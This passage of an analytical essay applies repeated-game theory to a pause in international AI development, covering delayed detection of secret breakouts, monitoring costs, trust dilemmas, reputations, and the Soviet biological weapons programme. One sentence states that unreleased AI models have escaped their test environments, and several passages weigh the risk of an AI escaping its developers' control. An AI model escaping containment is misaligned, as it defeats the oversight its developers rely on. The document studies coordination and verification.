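Over all rounds, the difference between public and private signals was not statistically significant, but the difference between public signals and perfect monitoring was. Players with private signals also coordinated fairly well, making the same choice 66% of the time, compared with 71% under public signals and 72% under perfect monitoring.

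People didn't seem to use the simple belief-free strategy. In this game, it would make cooperation 37 percentage points more likely after a good signal than after a bad one when signals are noisy, and 29 points more likely when monitoring is perfect. The actual differences were 25 points with public signals, 30 with private signals and 35 with perfect monitoring. Players reacted most strongly when the evidence was most accurate, which is when the strategy calls for a weaker reaction.

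Many players with private signals considered signals from several rounds. About a fifth appeared to keep a running score of good and bad signals and to cooperate as long as the score wasn't negative. Another tenth defected permanently after three bad signals in a row.

The players who always defected may help to explain why private signals worked. More than a quarter of potential partners behaved this way, so a bad signal was evidence that a new partner was one of them. A player who thought that 27% of partners always defected and the rest would cooperate should have raised that estimate to 77% after one bad signal. The differences among players made signals informative, as random cheating does in Bhaskar and van Damme's model.

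A's doubts about B could serve the same purpose, but they would fade if B behaved well. Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that B cheats in every period and a 90% chance that B never cheats. After twenty periods with only one alarm, A's suspicion falls to about 0.2%, and another alarm raises it only to about 1%. If B then started cheating constantly, A's suspicion would typically take about eighteen periods to reach 40%. A can respond faster if it allows for a change in B's policy, for example under a new leader, and gives recent alarms more weight than old ones.

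## Cheating that could succeed before it is found

Late news of a breach, as explained earlier, only requires B to be more patient. If the news always arrives L periods late, B has L + 1 periods of undisturbed advance and keeps the bargain if

dᴸ⁺¹ ≥ 1/2.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers proved a general version of this result in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (2011). They divide the periods among L + 1 separate games, or threads. If news can be three years late (L = 3), years 1, 5 and 9 belong to one thread, years 2, 6 and 10 to the next, and so on. Both players see the evidence about a thread's last turn before its next one. Each thread therefore works like a game with prompt evidence and a discount factor of dᴸ⁺¹.

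The method also works with noisy evidence, but it requires extra patience, which the rivals may not have. The plan in which both sides race after an alarm required a discount factor of at least 0.83. If alarms came a year late, each thread's discount factor would be only about 0.73, so the threaded plan would fail.

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that two patient players can cooperate even if some evidence never arrives, provided that the evidence that does arrive is almost perfect. The players wait long enough before responding that each has probably seen all the evidence that will arrive. The evidence must also show which period it concerns. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to fixed delays that differ from player to player, as when B sees A's conduct at once and A learns of B's conduct a year later.

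### When the cheater can end the game

All these results assume that punishment still hurts when it comes. A rival that wins during the delay has nothing left to fear.

Suppose B needs n periods of secret work to achieve a breakout, a decisive lead that A can no longer answer, and averages W from then on. If n is greater than L + 1, A responds first and the condition above still applies. If n is L + 1 or less, A's response comes too late, and B's average payoff from cheating is

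2(1 − dⁿ) + dⁿW.

If W is at least 1, this is more than B gets from the pause, whatever the discount factor. Patience can even make cheating more tempting. If W is 3 and the breakout takes one period, cheating is worth 2.5 when d is 0.5 and 2.9 when d is 0.9.

A small difference in timing can therefore determine whether the agreement holds. At a discount factor of 0.86, if A needs three years to respond, B keeps the agreement when it needs four years to break out but cheats when it needs only three.

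### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, concludes from this problem that no rational country would pause AI development. It argues that a pause would need four things, none of which is available: a game that goes on indefinitely, compliance that others can verify, a rational case for pausing, and uncertainty that favours caution.

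According to the essay, the game ends because at some level of capability an AI developer's lead starts to reinforce itself and its rivals give up. The essay argues that a country could cross this threshold in secret, whereas to win with a nuclear weapon it would have to use it, and its rivals would know within minutes and retaliate.

Players can cooperate even in a game that is certain to end eventually, because the discount factor allows for a constant chance of ending. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for such a game as a step in their argument. The essay is therefore mistaken that the theorem needs a positive probability that the game lasts forever.

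The essay makes a stronger argument when it adds that a breakout is one player's choice and rewards the player who makes it, a kind of move that the folk theorem's assumptions rule out. But a breakout removes the punishment only if it succeeds before the other side responds, so the possibility of winning doesn't by itself make a pause impossible.

The argument that nobody can verify compliance depends on "splice programs", the essay's term for research projects that look like ordinary AI development or safety work until they cross the threshold. If the evidence about B were the same whether it complied or cheated, the earlier proof would apply and no pause could hold.

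The essay takes this claim from a companion piece, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, which argues that the history of AI so far fits both a theory on which AI ends in disaster and one on which it turns out well. More years of the same history therefore can't settle which theory is right. That argument is about forecasts, and the evidence on whether B is running a banned project today is different, because a large project needs chips and electricity that an honest B would not use.

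A commenter on the companion piece objected that strong evidence is common and that people can learn a lot about AI risk from algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author replied that evidence helps only if it favours one theory over another, as it does with an asteroid, because astronomers agree on how asteroids move. By that test, a hidden data centre is more like the asteroid than like the future of AI.

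Part of the objection still holds. Another commenter suggested that countries could verify a pause by not building advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author accepted that hardware is easier to check than software, but said the threshold is a level of capability, not an amount of computing power. A better method might let B cross it with computers that the agreement allows. The author also doubted that an outsider could tell whether a pausing rival was using its computers for safety research or to cheat. This would be a weakness of any pause that permits safety research on machines that could also be used to cheat.

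### Regret and doubt

The essay next argues that even a verifiable pause in an endless game would be irrational. It uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A country that pauses would regret it most if a rival secretly won and the country became permanently subordinate to it. A country that advances would regret it most if others caught it and imposed sanctions or attacked. The essay treats the second loss as smaller, so the rule favours advancing, although it concedes in a footnote that this ranking is open to dispute if the penalty is nuclear war.

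The calculation assumes that secret defection remains possible, so it doesn't show that a verifiable pause would be irrational. It also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its own AI. Suppose a country loses 10 units if a secret rival beats it and 2 if it gets caught advancing. The largest regrets are then 10 from pausing and 2 from advancing. If advancing could also produce an AI that escapes the country's control, with a loss of 50 that pausing would have avoided, the largest regret from advancing becomes 50 and the rule favours pausing. Because the rule ignores how likely each outcome is, its result depends on which disasters are included.

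A commenter on the essay similarly argued that if the AI might be the only winner, a defector has nothing to gain, and that a pause could improve everyone's odds by giving researchers time to make AI safer. The author agreed that winning would become a gamble, but replied that verification would still be a problem and feared that a pause would favour the most reckless defectors, who would cut every corner to cross the threshold first.

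*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports both sides of this exchange. In its model of two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from an uncontrolled AI can exceed the benefit of winning. If the states think this harm is great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think the harm is smaller, there is a case where the leader pauses but the laggard still races because it sees a chance to overtake.

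The essay's last argument is that a country can pause safely only if it is almost certain that its rival isn't cheating. The essay adds that progress makes the threshold easier to reach, so each country grows more suspicious over time and the pause breaks down.

How certain A must be that B will cooperate depends on how much A could lose. Suppose B either follows the permanent trigger strategy or always advances, and A finds out which after one period. If the worst outcome for A is one period of −1 followed by a race, A does better to pause at first as long as it thinks the chance that B is cheating is below 83%. If a cheating B would break out and leave A with an average payoff of −10, that limit falls to about 7%. A therefore needs to be nearly certain because B might break out, and the remedy is to detect a breakout in time.

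The author's own tentative suggestion is that countries should develop AI jointly, so that none crosses the threshold alone.

### A threat that works without a future

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in which a successful cheater escapes all punishment. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop AI capabilities research for 36 months while continuing their safety research. The table shows what each country gets before it pays for monitoring.

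| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 3.2 to the cheater, 0.6 to the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI is worth 4. Each country expects half of that control unless one of them breaks out. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

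The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which the follower can accept or refuse. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and each then chooses whether to pause or advance in secret. Monitoring finds proof of a secret advance at random times, averaging *m* findings per month, and both countries see it.

The honest country can act on a finding only within the response window, *w*, which is the number of months between the start of a secret advance and the point at which it becomes decisive. If a finding comes within the window, the honest country restarts its own programme and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the breakout succeeds. The threat to restart is credible because the honest country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

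The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

Rearranging this gives the condition for deterrence:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring that the countries need. But each gains only 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. *m* can therefore be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/*m*, or 6.89 months.

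### Why a 32% chance of detection is enough

In Gan's example, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, a finding takes about 31 months on average, and a secret advance has only a 32% chance of being discovered within the window. This is still enough to deter cheating because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Success would raise its payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, while discovery would lower it by 1.5, to 1.0. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 just balances a 32% chance of losing 1.5.

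If a country tries to cheat anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds or values a breakout more than its rival thinks, it would succeed 68% of the time under the same monitoring. Holding the success rate to 10% would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times the highest level the countries are willing to pay for. Even at that highest level, 51% of attempts would succeed.

The minimum level of monitoring deters a country from cheating only if it fully trusts its rival. If it sees any chance that its rival is already cheating, it does better to cheat too. At the ceiling, where cheating has a 49% chance of being detected in time, the country does better to comply unless it thinks its rival is more than about 64% likely to be cheating.

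A larger prize makes cheating more tempting, but less than the essay's argument suggests. Raising the value of control in Gan's formulas raises the required chance of detection, which approaches 70% as the value grows without limit. The limit is below 100% because each country also expects half of the larger prize if it keeps the agreement. The result would be different if only a breakout could secure the prize.

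### Why the window shrinks

A follower six months behind a leader that has stopped takes 12 months to catch up, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the capacity for research every year. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, so the follower remains just as far behind. But a secret project that starts later has more computing power and closes the same gap in less time.

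| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but paying for it would leave both countries worse off than in a race. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, has proposed a much longer pause of five years. A visible lead that stays the same size could therefore falsely reassure negotiators.

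The date moves a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting after a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas | 2.5 |
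| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The agreement commits both countries to the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule at the end of the planned pause.

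Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that does most of its own research doesn't slow down as it nears the leader. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.89 months that the agreement needs. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce that requirement to 3.45 months, which would let these two countries begin a pause.

### What the dates take for granted

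The values that Gan assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. False findings would start races between honest rivals, and secret findings would bring back the problems of private evidence.

Gan also assumes that a follower succeeds once it passes the level at which the leader stopped. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader but still loses the race to AI that outperforms top human experts, because the leader restarts on schedule and gets there first, in month 39.6. If only the final result matters, this follower has no breakout to attempt. The clock applies if the follower could use a temporary lead to lasting effect.

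The model also fixes the value of mutual restraint at 2.5 throughout the pause. If both countries knew that their agreement would fail in month 18.9, restraint in month 18 might be worth much less, and the pause could start to break down earlier. But Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier by giving both countries more future benefits to protect.

The risk that the winner of a race loses control of its AI reduces the temptation to cheat, but it can also make the leader's threat to restart less credible. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. In Gan's simulation the risk is 80%, compared with 2.3% if both countries complete the 36-month pause. With those risks, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research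 gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### When only one country is hard to monitor

Gan uses the same detection rate for both countries, but the proof contains a separate condition for each. The rate at which monitoring finds a country's secret advances, multiplied by that country's response window, must be at least 0.383. The results that follow are derived from Gan's model and are not Gan's own findings. They keep the original payoffs and assume that A is transparent enough for B to see any advance at once. A then has no reason to cheat, so the agreement depends on detecting B's secret advances.

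The table shows the latest month, rounded, at which a 36-month pause can hold. It covers three cases: B is the follower, B is the leader and always needs 12 months to break out, and B is the leader and breaks out faster as its computing power grows.

| Average wait for a finding about B | B follows | B leads, fixed window | B leads, shrinking window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | Full pause | 21 |
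| 18 months | 19 | Full pause | 12 |
| 22.5 months | 12 | Full pause | 8 |
| 27 months | 6 | Full pause | 3 |
| 36 months | Never | Never | Never |

When the follower is the opaque side, its growing computing power steadily reduces the time A has to respond, so each loss of visibility shortens the pause. If A can expect to find cheating within 18 months on average, the result is the same as Gan's. If the average wait is 27 months, the pause can last less than a third as long, and if the wait is more than about 31 months, the pause can't begin.

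A's openness saves money that the two sides can spend on watching B, although it didn't loosen the earlier limit on noisy evidence. In Gan's example, the countries can't afford an average wait shorter than 18 months. Suppose that they split that budget evenly between watching each country, and that watching A then becomes free. The whole budget could go on B, which would halve the average wait to nine months. Even if B cost twice as much to monitor as each country in Gan's example, the pause could still last until month 18.9.

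When the opaque side, B, is the leader, A has no lead to protect it. The outcome depends on how long B would need to turn its advantage into a decisive one. If that always takes 12 months, monitoring that is good enough on the first day remains good enough for the rest of the pause. But B's computing power would grow too, which would shorten the time it needs. If a breakout requires as much progress as B would make in the first 12 months at full speed, one begun at the end of the first year would take about seven months. An opaque leader would then be harder to restrain than an opaque follower with the same chance of detection.

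A's position would be even weaker if B needed only six months of full-speed progress. The average wait for a finding would then have to be under 16 months on the first day of the pause and keep falling after that.

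## Whether the opaque side would gain from cheating

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that B gains by advancing while A pauses. But B may also fear what it would be building. If B prefers mutual restraint to a secret lead and expects A to pause, it has no reason to cheat, even if A can see nothing B does.

### When B prefers restraint

The payoffs below describe such a case, again with A's result first.

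| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A advances** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria even if the game is played only once, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. B therefore advances only if it fears that A will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma B gains by advancing no matter what A does.

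Let t be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing gives A an average of 3t, and advancing gives it 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. A does at least as well by pausing if 3t ≥ 1 + t, or t ≥ 1/2.

In general, let R be the payoff to mutual restraint, T to advancing alone, P to a mutual race and S to pausing alone. A should then pause if

t ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

A loses P − S by pausing if B advances, and R − T by advancing if B pauses. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so A does better to advance no matter how sure it is that B will pause.

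This formula assumes that both sides choose at once, but A's transparency also lets it pause first to show good faith. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gained nothing by doing so. If B wants restraint, however, it will pause once it sees A pause. If A doesn't pause first, both sides race and A gets 1, so pausing first requires only 3t ≥ 1, where t is now the chance that B wants restraint. The table shows how both thresholds rise as being left behind becomes worse for A.

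| A's payoff if it pauses alone | Confidence needed if both choose at once | Confidence needed if A visibly pauses first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| −3 | 80% | 67% |
| −9 | 91% | 83% |

### The argument that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from two assumptions that lead people to favour racing: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. If both are true, a rival might attack to stop the project. The state might also lose control of a system that could defeat any army, and even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power at home. A state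 that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race and add that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their case with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, which contradicts their text, because holding back would then always be best. If those two figures are swapped, holding back is the better choice for a side that is more than 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%, confident that the other will also hold back. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be enough, as they conclude.

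The result depends mostly on the 10, which is an assumption. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Americans think domination by China would be as bad as losing control, they build. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% confident that China would too. The confidence needed is one minus the chance of losing control, so that chance would have to reach 89% for 11% confidence to be enough.

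Katzke and Futerman also say the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race, but this isn't always true. If mutual restraint were worth 10, advancing alone 9, a mutual race 1 and pausing alone 0, both sides would much prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each would still need 50% confidence that the other would pause.

### How dangerous the technology must be

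Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for which game two countries face. Their model, written for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of the two will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also costs both of them c, which covers catastrophes such as losing control of the AI. If G is the extra value of coming first instead of second, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

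(0.5 − x) × G > c,

and a trust dilemma when c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of it from 50% to 80%. The left side is then 3, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 3.

With the same payoffs, the confidence each country needs is the left side divided by c. If the shared cost c is 4, each needs 75% confidence, and if it is 30, only 10%. Abraham and colleagues therefore differ from Katzke and Futerman mainly over how large the shared danger is. They expect countries to keep accelerating until both recognise the risks and can check each other's commitments. In a version with many rounds, they find that restraint can last even when c is small, if slower development brings better returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

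*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma in fewer steps. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. This result depends entirely on the weight given to relative power, because the formula leaves out the danger of losing control of AI.

That danger is decisive in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum. Let r be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and suppose that this would be m times as bad as winning would be good. The essay assumes that losing the race to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that nothing changes if neither side builds. Each side then prefers mutual restraint to building alone if

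r > 1/(1 + m).

The dividing line is a 10% risk if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that winning could be at least as good as losing control is bad, and that a leader might hope superintelligence would prevent death from ageing. If the two were equal, the line would be 50%.

A risk above the line doesn't mean that A can safely trust B. Under the essay's assumptions, A needs confidence of at least (1 − r)/(rm), which is close to certainty when the risk is just above the line. In the table, losing control is assumed to be nine times as bad as winning is good.

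| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed if defeat is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if defeat is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

The essay is right that the harm of being beaten doesn't affect which game the rivals face. But that harm does affect how much assurance they need, and according to the essay, assurance is the hard part of an agreement.

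In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends heavily on capability, they face a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

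Secrecy can make cheating more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as cooperating and puts the risk of catastrophe without coordination at roughly 10%. A country would then need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favor to have reason to defect. B is more likely to have such odds if A can't see it advancing and so doesn't speed up in response.

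### When a delay in discovering cheating stops mattering

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If either firm's released AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release.

The effect of this delay depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace even if the delay is very short. If it is intermediate, they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that raced would gain at first but lose once its rival found out. If the risk is high, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay, because a firm wouldn't gain from racing even if its rival never responded. So faster detection matters only when the risk is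 intermediate. But even when the risk is high, both firms racing remains an equilibrium under delayed release, so each must still expect the other to hold back if they are to keep to a safe pace.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. However, they assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its release. Unreleased models have recently escaped from their test environments, which suggests that secret work can be dangerous before release.

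### A rival whose fears are hidden

A can make its own estimate of the danger, but B's choice depends on what B's leaders believe. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, B faces a prisoner's dilemma when its leaders put the risk of losing control at 5%, and a trust dilemma when they put it at 20%.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks the same way, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, citing American opinion polls, open letters from researchers and international summits. These are weak evidence of what the leaders of a closed country think in private.

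A also has to ask whether a frightened B trusts it to pause. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B wants restraint and, if it does, an 80% chance that B expects A to pause. If B pauses only when both are true, the chance that it will pause is 56%. A can raise the 80% to almost 100% by pausing where B can see it, but A learns nothing from this about whether B wants restraint.

Being hard to monitor is also a problem for a B that wants restraint. It knows that A can't see its good behaviour, so it may fear that A will lose confidence and start racing. B might then advance in secret as insurance. Letting inspectors in would remove this fear, whereas a B that planned to cheat would want to keep them out. Refusing inspections is therefore some evidence that B plans to cheat, but B may only be protecting military secrets.

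Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that each suspect the other is a type that never stops racing. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. When trust is high enough, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### How a clean record builds a reputation

A might try to learn B's aims from B's record. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to always pause or always cheat. If alarms occur in 5% of honest periods and 30% of dishonest ones, each quiet period multiplies the odds that B is honest by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After ten quiet periods, A is about 95% confident that B is honest. A single alarm then divides the odds by six, and B needs about six more quiet periods to restore them.

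But a B that hopes to cheat later has a reason to pause now and build A's confidence. If both kinds of B pause, A can't tell them apart from their records.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson studied what happens over time to a reputation for behaving well. In their model, a long-lived player deals with a series of short-lived partners who see only noisy evidence of its conduct. The partners think the player may be committed to behaving well. This belief is valuable at first because it lets a sufficiently patient player earn almost as much as if it could bind itself, as Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown in 1992. But Cripps and colleagues proved that if the player has no such commitment, its partners will almost certainly find out eventually.

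The reputation fades because an alarm barely lowers A's trust once B has a long good record, so B can cheat occasionally and lose almost none of that trust. No single breach reveals the cheating, but many together do, because they produce more alarms than an honest B would. Under perfect monitoring, one breach would expose B, so the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

The theorem doesn't show how long this takes, and a pause of a few years might end first. Cripps and colleagues also give conditions under which the result holds when the observer is long-lived, as A is. Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extends the result to private reputations, where B doesn't know how much A trusts B.

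However, the theorem doesn't apply if good behaviour is already an equilibrium when the game is played only once. In the trust dilemma, B's best reply to a pause is to pause too, so a B that fears the technology can keep its reputation for restraint. The reputation fades if B would rather advance alone and has only been pretending otherwise.

A reputation can also last if new doubts keep arising. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should let a player's type change over time. Suppose A never lets its confidence in B exceed 95%, because B's leaders might change their minds or lose power. An alarm would then lower that confidence to 76%, which gives B more to lose from each breach.

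### What B's beliefs can tell A about its conduct

A could look for more direct evidence of what B wants. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. B would have similar difficulty convincing A that it wants restraint. Private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive state would give them too. Spending money just to show good faith is little better, because it would cost an aggressive state the same amount, and that state has even more to gain from appearing restrained.

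Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state can recover by keeping its word, such as assets placed in escrow. But a decisive advantage could be worth more than any deposit, and A could claim the deposit only if it discovered the breach. Escrow therefore can't replace evidence about B's conduct.

B's spending on AI safety research isn't strong evidence that it wants restraint either, since B would also want an AI it could control if it planned to win. Limits that slow B's developers are better evidence if B adopts them before A asks, because B would have less reason to accept the delay if it saw little danger. B's internal risk assessments could be better evidence still, as long as B didn't write them for A to find.

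A could also influence what B believes. If A shared test results that showed danger, in enough detail for B's scientists to reproduce them, it would at least know what evidence B had seen. Abraham and colleagues similarly call for the United States and China to share information, so that each knows the other recognises the danger.

The more A stands to lose, the stronger the evidence it needs. Suppose A starts out 40% confident that B wants restraint and will pause if A does. To reach 62%, A needs evidence that is about 2.5 times as likely if B wants restraint as if it doesn't. Several independent signs of concern might be enough. In the earlier example where a cheating B could break out before A responded, A needed about 93% confidence, which would require evidence about 20 times as likely if B wants restraint. Speeches and safety budgets are unlikely to be evidence that strong, so A would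 also need evidence of what B was doing.

B's aims could also change during the pause. Patell and Guest warn that a state's aims may shift when its leaders change or when dominance comes within reach. Successful safety research could also shift them. If it cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 5%, B could now gain by advancing alone, even if it had wanted restraint before. A would then need better evidence of B's conduct than it did at the start, unless the two sides agreed to end the pause.

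Even if the other side knew what B's leaders believed, a ministry or company that was less worried than they were could still run a secret project.

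## What arms control shows about open and closed rivals

The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the closest matches in arms control to an agreement between a transparent side, A, and an opaque side, B. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, agreeing not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The United States had already publicly closed its programme, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding one that would run for another two decades.

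### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities, as Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on did neither. A country that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki, only Russia has ever used this procedure, in 2022, over a debunked story about laboratories in Ukraine.

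At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

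Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the programme was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Biopreparat's own managers weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions. One strong warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

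Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a major Biopreparat laboratory, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it to Western leaders. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* likewise describes Kremlin records of a decision to continue the concealment after the defection. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, an official named Ken Alibek brought the Soviet reply to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. Alibek later defected too.

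Chas (2022) notes that the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only in the 1990s, after defections. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but the officers who had run it kept their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military biological facilities, then let the talks on access fail. In 2014 three of those facilities were still closed to outsiders.

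### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

American openness did little to reassure the Soviet side. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend KGB briefings, which claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and had moved the work to universities and private companies. Closing the known laboratories could not disprove this claim, and officials who were hiding their own weapons work in a civilian organisation may have found it easy to believe.

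Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. The scientists' memories therefore show what officials told the workforce, but are weaker evidence of what the leadership believed. The documents from the programme's founding remain secret.

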